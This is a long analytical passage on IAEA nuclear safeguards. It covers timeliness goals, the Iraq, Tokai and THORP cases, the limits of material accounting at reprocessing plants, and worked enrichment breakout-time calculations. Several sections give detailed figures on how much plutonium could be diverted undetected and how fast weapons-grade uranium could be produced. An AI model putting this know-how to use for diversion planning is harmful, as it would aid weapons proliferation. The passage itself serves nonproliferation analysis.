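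That leaves deterrence, which Avenhaus and Krieger reduce to one inequality. If a state gains $d$ for each year that its violation goes unnoticed and loses $b$ when inspectors detect it, it will obey the rules as long as the expected delay before detection is shorter than $b/d$ years. By this reasoning, even slow inspections can deter if the penalty is heavy enough. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that nobody has estimated $b$ or $d$ for a real government, so the agency cannot use the inequality to decide how many visits to make.

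### Iraq's plan to beat the timetable

Iraq is known to have planned a diversion around the inspectors' visits. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build a single weapon by about April 1991. Its secret enrichment plants were years from producing enough material, so it intended to use IAEA-safeguarded fuel from its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The fuel included about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, which France had supplied, and a somewhat larger amount enriched to 80% from the Soviet Union. Together these were roughly enough for one bomb. Engineers were to dissolve the fuel, recover the uranium and enrich the Soviet part further in a small set of centrifuges.

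IAEA inspectors visited the fuel about every six months. They found everything in place in November 1990, and their next routine visit would have fallen around May 1991, after the date by which Iraq hoped to have its weapon. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the effort. The outside world learned of the plan only in 1995, when Iraq disclosed it after Hussein Kamel, the minister who had directed it, defected.

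Iraq would probably have missed its deadline even without the war, because it had no finished weapon design and no practice in handling this fuel on such a scale. But the timeliness goals assume a state that takes safeguarded material all at once and tries to make a weapon before inspectors detect the loss, and Iraq's plan shows that this is less far-fetched than it had seemed. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA had defended its inspection plans for the large Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, calling them "more than adequate to detect any attempted diversion".

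Inspectors would have found the loss easily, because a research reactor's fuel comes in separate pieces that they count. The agency's goal at such reactors was to detect a single missing assembly, which usually held no more than 400 grams of HEU. The weak point was the six-month interval between inspections, which is twice the later published goal for irradiated fuel and six times the goal for fresh HEU. The rules may have permitted the longer gap, because the goals concern a full SQ at a facility and Iraq's fuel was divided between fresh and irradiated stocks. Monthly inspections would very likely have exposed the plan months before Iraq could complete it, because Iraq was far from being the fully prepared state that can finish in ten days.

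### Longer goals for states with a clean record

However, governments were most alarmed by Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors had missed altogether. In *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020), Mayhew cites an estimate that it could have produced a weapon by the autumn of 1993. No timeliness goal could have helped, because inspectors were visiting declared material on schedule while the work went on elsewhere.

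The agency therefore sought the means to look for undeclared activities. In 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to places beyond its declared plants. If a state has both this protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can eventually conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, having found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The agency calls this the broader conclusion and first drew it in 1999. Mayhew reports that reaching it usually takes four to ten years and that the agency reviews it annually. By the end of 2020 only one state, Libya, had lost its broader conclusion.

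The 2001 glossary permits longer timeliness goals for states that have received the broader conclusion. A ten-day conversion time assumes that the state already has a finished and tested secret workshop. A state without one must either build it after the diversion or risk discovery while building it beforehand, and in both cases inspectors have more time to detect the diversion. The resulting combination of old and new measures, with fewer routine inspections at some plants, is called integrated safeguards. The agency first applied them in Australia in 2001, and the Board accepted a general framework in March 2002. By 2018, they covered 42 of the 53 non-nuclear-weapon states that had nuclear facilities and both agreements in force (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*).

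The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the inspection interval depend on a search for things that a state would take care to hide. If the agency overlooks a workshop, it will also inspect the declared stocks too rarely for timely detection of material diverted there. The longer goals therefore remove some of the protection that frequent inspections would have given against a missed workshop.

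Limited funding also affected inspection schedules, because the IAEA has to decide where a visit is worth most. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, notes that the number of SQs under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010 while the number of inspection days stayed roughly constant. Carlson and colleagues report that the total had reached 212,814 SQs by the end of 2018.

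### From uniform rules to a plan for each state

Until then the agency had relied on a rulebook called the Safeguards Criteria, which its staff developed between 1988 and 1995. It prescribed the checks and their frequency for each type of plant and material, and applied equally to every state. In 2004 the agency began extending the more flexible approach, called the state-level concept, to all states.

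Under this concept, analysts use acquisition path analysis to set targets for detecting each step a particular state might take. A target might be a given probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain period. They then choose which inspections to make, and how often, to meet those targets. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists six factors they may consider, including the state's nuclear industry and technical skills, its cooperation with inspectors, and whether the agency can make short-notice random inspections there.

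Several member states objected in 2012 that the agency had not explained the concept properly or asked the Board to approve it, and some feared that tailoring inspections to countries would let politics influence its conclusions. Two years of argument ended in 2014 with a resolution of the agency's General Conference that required the agency to stay strictly within existing safeguards agreements and to consult the states concerned when it drew up their plans. The plans remain internal, and according to Mayhew, the agency does not show a plan even to the state it covers, although it discusses the practical arrangements for inspections with that state.

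The 2022 glossary's definition of detection time reflects the new approach. In 2001, detection time was a limit for inspectors, the longest period that might pass between a diversion and its detection. In 2022 it is "an estimate of the time available for detection of a step" on the way to weapons-usable metal, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the path. The estimate depends on the particular state's situation.

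Suppose two states each hold spent fuel. One has no reprocessing plant, and analysts judge that it would need a year after the diversion to build one and extract the plutonium. The other already has a suitable plant and could finish in a month. The old rules set a detection time of about three months for both. The new definition sets it at a year for the first state and a month for the second, so inspectors could visit the first less often and should visit the second more often. This would meet Cochran's complaint that the agency ignored a country's existing reprocessing plants, but the timetable would depend on the accuracy of the analysts' estimate, which outsiders cannot check.

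The 2001 edition of the glossary gave timeliness detection goals of one month, three months and one year. The corresponding chapter of the 2022 edition has no entry for the timeliness detection goal and defines the "timeliness component" of an inspection goal without giving figures. It still lists the conversion times and describes them as determining the requirements for timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria, so the goals have not simply lapsed. Carlson and colleagues, writing in 2020, still list all of the goals and report that the agency continues to use the Criteria to some extent, but they think both the quantity and the timeliness goals need rethinking for a system based on assessing whole states.

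### Whether the agency meets its goals

The IAEA reports on its performance to member states in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report. The report is confidential, although copies have often leaked, and the public receives only a summary of the conclusions. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, complained in 2017 that even member states could no longer tell from the full report whether inspections were on time.

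Heinonen (2017), in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, compares three editions of the agency's safeguards report and argues that they shifted from recording performance to recording activity. The report for 2000 gave separate results for quantity and timeliness. At facilities with direct-use material, the agency had fully met its timeliness goals in 85% of cases and partly met them in another 7%. "Partly" meant, among other things, that inspectors had completed the required checks in more than 70% of the intervals. The report also analysed why each failure occurred. The report for 2010 combined quantity and timeliness into a single count of facilities where inspectors had met their objectives, and dropped the separate results for direct-use material. The report for 2015 gave no such results, only the numbers of facilities, inspections and working days.

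Roberts is more critical of the earlier years, writing that the agency "rarely met the goals" and lacked the resources to inspect much more. This is hard to reconcile with 85% in 2000, unless Roberts means that the agency rarely met them everywhere at once. Heinonen's percentages deserve more weight because they come directly from the agency's report, though they are the agency's assessment of its own work. A missed goal means that inspectors could not have noticed a diversion as soon as they were supposed to, but it is not evidence that one occurred.

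The agency argues for moving away from uniform goals because a fixed timetable repeatedly sends inspectors to plants in states that pose little risk, and it wants to concentrate inspections where a diversion would matter most. Roberts supplies the best evidence for this view, despite doubting how well the goals were met. In the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the agency appeared to be meeting its timeliness goals while the violations went on, and it detected only North Korea's, so meeting the goals evidently did not ensure that it would detect serious violations.

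That is a good reason to measure other things as well, but not to withhold the results on timeliness. Heinonen accepts that some of the changes followed naturally from integrated safeguards. But the agency's internal guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for both facilities and states, so it should be able to report how often it meets them. Confidentiality need not prevent this, since the report for 2000 explained each failure without naming the facility or the country.

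## Why large plants cannot be checked quickly by accounting alone

An inspector who arrives on time still has to notice that material is missing. At a store of sealed casks or a research reactor, inspectors can do this mostly by counting. But bulk-handling facilities, which include plants that dissolve spent fuel, press plutonium powder into pellets or enrich uranium gas, have few separate objects to count. Their operators have to weigh, sample and analyse the material to know how much they have, and every measurement has some error. At a large plant, these errors can add up to many SQs.

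### The material balance

Material accountancy works much like a financial audit. Over a set period, usually a year, the operator records what enters and leaves the plant, then stops work and measures what is inside. The difference between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing inventory}$$

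Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg (including measured waste) and finds 530 kg at the closing stocktaking. According to its records, it should have 550 kg, so the MUF is 20 kg.

A plant's MUF is almost never exactly zero, and it can be negative. Diversion and theft are possible causes of a shortfall, but Kuperman and colleagues list several innocent ones. Powder sticks in the cracks and corners of the equipment, which is known as hold-up. Scrap and waste pile up in forms that are hard to measure, and operators make mistakes. The IAEA stressed in its 1983 booklet that measurement uncertainty is not a physical loss. An MUF of 20 kg therefore doesn't prove that anyone has taken 20 kg. Material can also be missing when the MUF is zero, because an error in the other direction can cancel a real loss. A state could also divert material without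 creating any MUF by falsifying the books, for instance by understating how much plutonium came in. Inspectors check some of the operator's measurements for this reason.

### How large a loss has to be

If the errors in the four terms are independent, the standard error of the MUF is

$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{opening}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{receipts}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{shipments}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{closing}}^2}.$$

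In a year, much more plutonium passes through a large reprocessing plant than stays inside, so errors in measuring the flow dominate the uncertainty in the plant's material balance. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that the IAEA expected this uncertainty to be 1% in 1990 and still did in 2001. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is a standard error of 80 kg.

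Inspectors have to decide how large an MUF should raise an alarm. The IAEA's advisers recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest plant's MUF will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, which puts the alarm threshold at about 132 kg. For a real loss to push the MUF over that threshold 95% of the time, it must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

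$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 80 \text{ kg} = 3.29 \times 80 \text{ kg} \approx 263 \text{ kg}.$$

That is about 33 SQs. A loss of one SQ, 8 kg, is a tenth of a standard error and has about a 6% chance of raising an alarm. The chance is 5% even when nothing is missing, so the balance is almost useless for determining whether 8 kg has been lost. The IAEA pointed out in 1983 that inspectors could still detect a diversion smaller than their goal, though with a lower probability. At a plant of this size, losing one SQ raises the chance of an alarm by only about one percentage point.

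The published figure for such a plant is slightly lower, at 246 kg. Marvin Miller calculated it in 1990 for the reprocessing plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, using the same formula and the same 1% error. His figure implies a standard error of about 75 kg and a throughput of about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year. He therefore seems to have assumed that the 800 tonnes of spent fuel the plant was to process each year would contain a little over 0.9% plutonium, rather than the 1% used to get the round figure of 8,000 kg.

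By Miller's figures, an MUF of about 123 kg would be enough to raise an alarm, and a loss of 246 kg would raise one 95% of the time. Lyman interprets the 246 kg as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened, which isn't quite right.

For a time, the IAEA used the formula to set an official standard, the "accountancy verification goal", which was to detect whatever loss current measurements could reveal, even if that was far more than one SQ. The term had disappeared from the agency's rulebook by 1991. Lyman notes that some saw its removal as tightening standards, but thinks it could equally have been a way to hide how poorly accounting performs.

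Lyman would also accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001, but this would help very little here. If inspectors treated any shortfall as an alarm, they would raise a false alarm at an honest plant half the time and still detect a loss of 8 kg only 54% of the time. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the warnings or switch the system off.

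The difficulty comes from the size of the plant. With a 1% measurement error, an annual balance can detect the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability only if the plant handles no more than about 243 kg of plutonium a year, roughly 3% of Rokkasho's planned throughput. The plutonium and HEU plants under safeguards in 1983 were small, and the IAEA said that year that accounting could meet a goal of one SQ at all but one of them. At a few large LEU plants, the agency had to accept goals of up to five SQs, which it argued was less serious because inspectors might still catch the state during the further processing that LEU needs.

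The 6% is the chance of detection from the annual balance alone. Resident inspectors, seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras along the route to the machine that cuts up the fuel raise that chance. Kuperman and colleagues consider these measures useful but no substitute for better accounting, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much these measures add. The true chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg is therefore higher than 6% by an unknown amount.

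### Closing the balance every week

Closing the balance more often lowers the detectable loss, because less material passes through in each period. If the same plant closed its balance every week, about 154 kg would pass through in each period. A 1% error would be about 1.5 kg, and the detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg, less than one SQ.

Frequent balances also increase the chance of a false alarm. If each of 52 weekly tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant with no diversion would average two or three false alarms a year. Inspectors could raise the threshold until the chance of any false alarm in a year is 5%, but the detectable loss would then be about 7.3 kg, just below one SQ.

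Measuring the inventory is a larger problem, because a plant cannot stop every week for a full stocktaking. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by using instruments to estimate the material inside tanks and equipment while the plant runs. Computers combine the instrument readings with records of what has entered and left. But these estimates are less accurate than measurements made after a clean-out, and each balance needs two, one at the start and one at the end.

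Suppose the equipment holds 50 kg of plutonium and the instruments measure it with a standard error of 6%, or 3 kg. The two inventories then contribute much more error than the week's flow, and the smallest detectable loss rises to about 15 kg. Reducing it to 8 kg would require measuring the inventory with a standard error of about 1.3 kg, or 2.7%.

Even perfect inventories would not solve the problem of slow diversion. A state that takes 8 kg over a year removes about 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error. Inspectors can add the weekly balances together so that random errors, such as those from unrepresentative samples, partly cancel, but a calibration error accumulates. If an instrument reads 0.1% too high on everything that enters, the books of this plant will show 8 kg missing by the end of the year, just as they would if someone had diverted it.

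| What inspectors test | Standard error | Loss detectable 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One annual balance, with a 1% error on the flow | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One weekly balance, ignoring inventory errors | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |
| One weekly balance, with a 3 kg error in each inventory | 4.5 kg | 15 kg |
| The sum of 52 such balances, if errors on the flow are independent from week to week | 12 kg | 39 kg |
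| The sum of 52 such balances, if the same error on the flow recurs every week | 80 kg | 264 kg |

Real plants have both kinds of error, so they fall between the last two rows. Even in the better case, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg over the year is only about 17%. Weekly balances are therefore good at detecting a state that takes a lot at once, but much less effective if it takes small amounts over many weeks.

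### Sequential tests

Near-real-time accountancy produces a series of balances. Judging each one separately would discard information, because several small shortfalls in a row may be suspicious even if none is alarming alone. Sequential tests accumulate this evidence, and after each new balance they either raise an alarm or continue with more data.

A common version keeps a running total. Each week the analyst adds the new MUF and subtracts a fixed allowance $k$, so that small errors do not build up into an alarm. If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero:

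$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \text{MUF}_n - k)$$

The test raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds a chosen limit. With an allowance of 1 kg, a limit of 6 kg and weekly shortfalls of 2.5, 0.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 3 kg, the running total $S_n$ is 1.5, 1, 3, 4, 5.5 and 7.5 kg, so the alarm comes in the sixth week. A test that looked at each week separately, with its threshold set for a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, would need a shortfall of about 4.8 kg in a single week to raise an alarm, so it would miss all six.

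Adding balances together also removes much of the inventory error. One week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, so if it is measured 3 kg too high, the MUF is 3 kg too low in the first week and 3 kg too high in the second. In a plain sum of many weeks, these errors cancel, except for those in the first and last inventories.

The disadvantage is that the test delays the alarm. In the example, the apparent shortfall reached 8 kg in the fourth week, two weeks before the alarm. Plutonium compounds have a conversion time of one to three weeks, so the alarm might come too late if the loss was real. A state that took 154 grams a week would also stay well below the allowance of 1 kg, so the running total would keep returning to zero. A smaller allowance would make the test more sensitive to slow losses, but also to calibration errors that look the same.

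### Tokai

Some of the best-documented discrepancies at plants under IAEA safeguards occurred at Japan's nuclear centre at Tokai. Its plutonium fuel plant started up in 1988, and the operator, PNC, soon noticed that a lot of powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets for handling plutonium. PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States built a system to measure this hold-up without dismantling the equipment, but the overall uncertainty was still about 15%.

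By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was hold-up, a 15% uncertainty amounted to about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out at 95% confidence that a full SQ was missing. It asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public that year. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced old gloveboxes at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

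Most of the missing plutonium had thus been in the plant all along, which supports the IAEA's warning against treating a discrepancy as a diversion. But establishing this took more than two years from the public disclosure, even though the agency aimed to check such material every month. A state that had diverted the plutonium could have given the same explanation and gained as much time.

Scrap at Tokai caused a similar problem. According to press reports, the site held 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap in the mid-1990s, much of it too impure for the instruments to measure well. Measurement errors ranged from 10 to 50%, compared with an international standard of 4%. With a 10% error, a stock of 150 kg has a standard error of 15 kg and a detectable loss of about 49 kg, or six SQs. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that chemists could analyse it accurately, and announced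 a five-year programme for this in 1998.

The largest figure comes from Tokai's reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg (about 25 SQs) less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained. This was a shipper-receiver difference, which compares the sender's estimate of the plutonium in the fuel with the amount measured after the fuel is dissolved. The sender calculates its estimate from reactor records, so some of the 206 kg may never have existed.

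A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings left over from the fuel and 29 kg to the decay of plutonium into americium. That left 59 kg unexplained. The explanation is plausible, but Lyman reasonably doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The original 206 kg was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed, so 59 kg is about 0.8%, within the 1% error expected at such plants. But 59 kg is more than seven SQs, and the accounts cannot show whether it is an error or a loss.

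### The leak at THORP

In 2005 a British plant accidentally lost a large amount of plutonium, which tested how soon accounting would reveal a real loss. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, cut spent fuel into short pieces, dissolved it in nitric acid and sent the solution to one of two accountancy tanks. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, explain that these tanks hung from weighing devices so that operators could measure their contents accurately. Operators then compared the plutonium in each tank with the amount calculated from the fuel's history in the reactor. They also shut the plant for a full stocktaking at least every six months.

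A feed pipe to one tank cracked just before the point where the solution would have been weighed. From 1996 operators had stirred the tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see if this would make the accounting measurements more accurate. The extra movement helped wear out the pipe. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, the safety regulator found that the leak had begun before 28 August 2004. In January 2005 the pipe broke completely and the leak grew much worse. Operators found it with a camera in April, after at least eight months. The US Department of Energy, citing the company's board of inquiry, puts the delay at nine months.

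By then 83,000 litres of solution had collected on the floor of a shielded, steel-lined cell. Accounts differ on how much plutonium it contained. An early newspaper report in the NRC's files gives about 200 kg, and Lyman gives 190 kg. According to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, the regulator's later investigation put it at around 160 kg, along with 22 tonnes of uranium. The regulator's plutonium figure, equal to 20 SQs, is probably the best because it came after the company had recovered the liquid.

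Accounting eventually exposed the leak after other systems had failed. A gauge meant to detect liquid on the cell floor had stuck. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that it had been signalling a low-level alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000, and staff had become used to ignoring it. A floor sample in August 2004 contained uranium, but nobody acted on it. In early 2005 the accounts began to show less uranium and plutonium reaching the tanks than the records predicted. Staff first blamed calculation errors, and took until late March to confirm that the difference was real.

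Kuperman and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced safeguards cannot come close to the IAEA's standards for timely detection. The eight months somewhat overstate the case, because the leak was small until January and probably released most of the solution in the three months or so before the discovery. No one was trying to hide the leak, and the plutonium never left the building, whereas a thief would have had to get it past the shielding, cameras and guards. But three months is a long time to overlook many SQs, particularly when nobody is falsifying the records. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's safeguards agency, were present continuously with their own instruments, and Lyman found no sign that they had noticed the loss any sooner.

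The leak's implications for near-real-time accountancy are less clear. In 2001 the company and Euratom had described such a system at THORP as "fully operational", yet after the leak the company said that its accounting was not designed to track material in anything like real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff, but there may be a more charitable explanation. The accounts for the later stages of the process started from the amount weighed in the accountancy tanks, and the solution escaped before it got there, so a system covering only those stages would not have detected the loss. However, the plant's computers also recorded how much liquid left the previous tank and how much reached the accountancy tanks, and these volumes no longer matched once the leak had grown. The data could therefore have provided a prompt warning, at least in the last months, but operators did not routinely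 look at them, and this contributed to the failure as much as any shortcoming in measurement.

### Rokkasho

Japan's new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is the most important test of whether better design can overcome these limits. Specialists from several countries began developing its safeguards in the early 1990s, while the plant was still being designed. The system includes instruments that monitor the solutions inside the process, so that inspectors can follow the plutonium between stocktakings. It also includes an on-site laboratory where the IAEA can have samples analysed. The agency shares this laboratory with the operator to save money, which Lyman criticises because it creates an opportunity for tampering.

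Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that the plant's safeguards system could not come close to detecting the loss of one SQ, even with an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8%. At a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, the smallest detectable loss would be 184 to 211 kg. The monitoring instruments are less accurate. Kuperman and colleagues report a total uncertainty of 6% for one system that measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium.

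Johnson proposed adding other measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random visits at short notice. This is sensible, because a visit can reveal an unexplained pipe or a broken seal even when the accounts are poor. But Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such measures were not yet in place at Rokkasho. The designers of the plant's safeguards said success depended most on the "open and full cooperation" of the state and the operator. Japan has generally cooperated, and the IAEA has never accused it of intending to divert material, but a state that meant to divert plutonium would have good reason to cooperate less.

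The plant has yet to begin commercial operation. Construction started in 1993, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) reports 27 postponements, the latest caused largely by a long review of the plant's earthquake resistance. The current completion deadline is the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the prefecture's governor said the plant would certainly miss this deadline, while the government insisted that the date stood. The operator finished presenting its case to the nuclear regulator in June, according to Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026), but nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reported in September that the plant was still incomplete. Even if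 the operator meets the deadline, it does not plan to start cutting up and reprocessing fuel until between October 2027 and March 2028, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025).

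## How a breakout time is calculated

A state that wants weapons-grade uranium quickly may not bother to hide it. It can turn its declared enrichment plant over to HEU in full view of the inspectors, or expel them first. Detection is then the easy part, and what matters is how long the enrichment takes. Analysts call this the breakout time: the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon from its existing stocks and plants. It leaves out the work of building the device. In its simplest form it is

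$$t_{\text{breakout}} = \frac{W}{C} + t_{\text{setup}},$$

where $W$ is the enrichment work required, $C$ is the work the plant can do in a year, and $t_{\text{setup}}$ is the time to rearrange the centrifuges and fill them with gas.

### Separative work

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams, a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. It neither creates nor destroys uranium, so both the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must balance:

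$$F = P + T, \qquad x_F F = x_P P + x_T T.$$

Here $F$, $P$ and $T$ are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. Together the two equations give the feed needed for a given product:

$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T}.$$

The work depends on how far apart the plant has to drive the two streams. Physicists measure this with a value function,

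$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure one. They chose this form because, in theory, a centrifuge then adds the same amount of value each year whatever the enrichment of the gas inside it, so a single number can describe its capacity. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in, each weighted by mass:

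$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F).$$

With masses in kilograms, the answer is in separative work units (SWU).

### Three stocks, one plant

Suppose a state wants one SQ of HEU (25 kg of uranium-235) at 90% enrichment, which is 27.8 kg of uranium. Its plant can do 4,500 SWU a year, about the capacity Jones (2011) calculated in *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability* for Iran's main plant at Natanz.

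If the state starts with uranium at 3.67%, a typical level for reactor fuel, and leaves 0.3% in the tails, it needs

$$F = 27.8 \times \frac{0.900 - 0.003}{0.0367 - 0.003} \approx 739 \text{ kg}$$

of feed, of which about 712 kg ends up as tails. The values are $V(0.9) = 1.758$, $V(0.003) = 5.771$ and $V(0.0367) = 3.028$, so

$$W = 27.8 \times 1.758 + 711.6 \times 5.771 - 739.4 \times 3.028 \approx 1{,}917 \text{ SWU}.$$

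Dividing by 4,500 gives 0.43 of a year, or about five months. The same steps for two other stocks give very different times:

| Starting material | Tails | Feed needed | Work | Time at 4,500 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.71%) | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 435 days |
| Uranium at 3.67% | 0.3% | 739 kg | 1,917 SWU | 155 days |
| Uranium at 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

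None of these times includes set-up. The last row uses much richer tails because a state in a hurry would not spend time extracting the last of the uranium-235. Running the tails down to 0.3% would save 7 kg of feed but take about ten days.

Cochran published a similar table, in which producing 25 kg of 93.5% HEU from natural uranium takes 5,422 SWU at 0.25% tails. That amount of HEU contains only 23.4 kg of uranium-235, so a full SQ at that enrichment would take about 5,800 SWU.

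### Why most of the work comes early

It seems odd that going from 0.7% to 3.67% should be harder than going from 3.67% to 90%. But if the state enriches natural uranium in four steps, with 0.3% tails throughout, the work divides like this:

| Step | Uranium fed in | Uranium coming out | Work | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 3.67% | 6,060 kg | 739 kg | 3,442 SWU | 64% |
| 3.67% to 20% | 739 kg | 126 kg | 1,404 SWU | 26% |
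| 20% to 60% | 126 kg | 42 kg | 387 SWU | 7% |
| 60% to 90% | 42 kg | 28 kg | 126 SWU | 2% |

Natural uranium has about 140 kg of uranium-238 for every kilogram of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment the ratio is 26 to one, at 20% it is four to one, and at 60% there is more uranium-235 than uranium-238. Each step improves the ratio by a factor of between five and seven, so each needs a chain of centrifuges of roughly similar length. But the amount of uranium that has to go through the chain falls sharply. Over five tonnes of unwanted material leave the process in the first step, and only 14 kg in the last.

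This arithmetic is behind the statement that uranium at 20% is nine-tenths of the way to a bomb, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) and many other places. The statement is accurate for the enrichment work but less accurate for the time, because a plant designed for the early steps does the later ones badly, as the Iranian estimates below show.

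### What moves the answer

The five months for a stock at 3.67% depends on several choices that have nothing to do with the formula. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change to the 3.67% example | Time |
|---|---|
| No change | 155 days |
| Tails of 1.5% instead of 0.3% | 90 days |
| 20 kg of HEU for the weapon instead of 27.8 kg | 112 days |
| 16 kg of HEU | 90 days |
| The same centrifuges, each doing 0.74 SWU a year instead of 0.89 | 187 days |
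| Two weeks to reconfigure the plant | 169 days |
| Material for four weapons | 622 days |

Richer tails save time but use more feed. In the table, they raise the required stock from 739 kg to 1,133 kg. A state with plenty of LEU can therefore break out faster than one with just enough, even if their plants are identical. *Coming Up Short*, a commentary on the 2026 talks between the United States and Iran, uses tails of 1.5% and gets 40 kg of feed and 40 SWU for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium.

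Analysts also disagree about how much HEU a weapon takes. Jones uses 20 kg. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, a 2012 estimate from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, assumes 16 kg plus 5% for manufacturing losses. Many others use 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium and call it a significant quantity (SQ), although a true SQ is 11% more. Combining the 16 kg assumption with 1.5% tails shortens the breakout time in the example from five months to about seven weeks, with no extra machines.

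Some reports give the mass of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, while others give only the mass of the uranium in it, which is about two-thirds of the total. The Wisconsin Project's timetable requires 914 kg of hexafluoride, which contains about 618 kg of uranium. Mistaking the first figure for the mass of uranium would overstate the amount of uranium by nearly half.

Centrifuge output also varies. Jones used 0.89 SWU a year for Iran's first model, the IR-1, while his critics thought it had fallen to 0.74. Both figures are far below the 2 SWU that Cochran had assumed for the Pakistani machine that Iran copied. Cochran credits the machines of the European company Urenco with about 40 SWU, so a few hundred of them could match the output of a hall full of IR-1s.

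Two weeks of set-up time adds little to the 435 days a state needs if it starts with natural uranium, but it lengthens the estimate for the 60% stock from five days to nineteen. The more highly enriched the stock, the less the estimate depends on the separative work, which is easy to calculate, and the more it depends on how fast engineers can change the pipes, which is mostly guesswork. Cochran quotes Miller's observation that a centrifuge plant reaches full production within hours of a change, so filling the machines is the smaller part of the delay.

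The time needed to produce material for several weapons does not always rise in proportion to their number. Jones calculated how long a plant of 100,000 SWU a year, still too small to fuel one large power reactor, would take to produce HEU from uranium at 4.1%. Enough for one weapon would take 16 days and enough for five would take 37, because the plant has to be filled only once for each stage of the process. A government with such a plant would seem to have little reason to stop at one. The Arms Control Association argues that a government would be unlikely to risk a breakout for a single untested bomb, in which case the usual definition of breakout time understates how long other countries would have to respond. But a state that wanted five might still regard the first as protection while it made the rest.

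These calculations assume that the plant's capacity is fixed, but a state might also add centrifuges during the breakout. *Coming Up Short* gives a rough model of this for a plant of 5,000 SWU a year that starts with 300 kg of uranium at 3.67% and needs 1,000 kg for a weapon. If the state installs about 340 basic centrifuges a month, it needs roughly nine months to produce enough material for a weapon, not counting time for reconfiguration. If it installs about 1,000 a month, each doing 6 SWU a year, it needs four to five months. Almost all of the time saved comes from centrifuges that were in storage or not yet built when the breakout began.

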